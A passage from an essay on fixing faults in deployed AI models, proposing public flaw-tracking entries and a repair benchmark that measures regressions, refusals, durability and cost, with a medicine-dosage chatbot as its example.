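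A reporting scheme would do more for repair if it tracked each flaw after it was reported. A public entry could give the date of the report, the versions affected, what the developer did and whether an outsider had confirmed the result. Recording a decision not to repair would also be useful, because customers could then add their own safeguards. Over time, these entries would supply some of the figures missing from companies' incident reports.

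### What a repair benchmark would have to measure

The renamed NeurIPS track could already accept a benchmark for repair. The benchmark's designers would start with frozen copies of models that acquired faults in ordinary training, since planted faults may be easier to remove. Retired commercial models would be especially useful if companies released the weights and a list of user-reported faults. Each repair method would have to do well on several measures.

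| Measure | Test for the dosage chatbot |
|---|---|
| Success in use | The chatbot writes complete answers to parents' questions, in several languages |
| Consistency | Its dose per kilogram agrees with its daily limit |
| Regressions | Other answers that were right stay right |
| Refusals | It still answers safe questions about medicines |
| Durability | The correction survives later training and other repairs |
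| Cost | The work and delay compare well with those of a filter or a replacement |

Regressions need a separate count because corrections can offset them in the overall score. Suppose a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly before a repair and 9,100 afterwards. The repair might have corrected 100 answers and broken none, or corrected 400 and broken 300. Accuracy rises by one percentage point in both cases, but few hospitals would accept a repair that made 300 correct answers wrong.

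Ruling out rare regressions also takes a lot of testing. If a repair breaks none of 3,000 randomly chosen answers that used to be right, we can be about 95% confident that it breaks fewer than one in 1,000. For a chatbot that correctly answers a million medical questions a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 new errors daily. The designers would therefore need to test the most dangerous subjects more heavily. They would also need to keep some questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass the test.

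Benchmark designers should not combine everything into one score. A single ranking would attract more competitors, but a hospital and a homework app would weigh wrong answers against unnecessary refusals differently. A reasonable compromise would be to set a maximum for regressions and refusals, then rank the methods that stay below it by how many faults they correct.

Durability is the hardest measure to fit into a benchmark, because researchers can simulate a year of updates but can't be sure the simulation resembles real updates. A conference track could address this by accepting follow-up studies of particular repairs as Registered Reports. Reviewers would judge a study by how many people relied on the model and how much harm the fault could do, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would weigh a critique by the influence of its target. For hosted models, the developer would also have to let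 outsiders test the versions before and after the repair, which companies rarely allow now.
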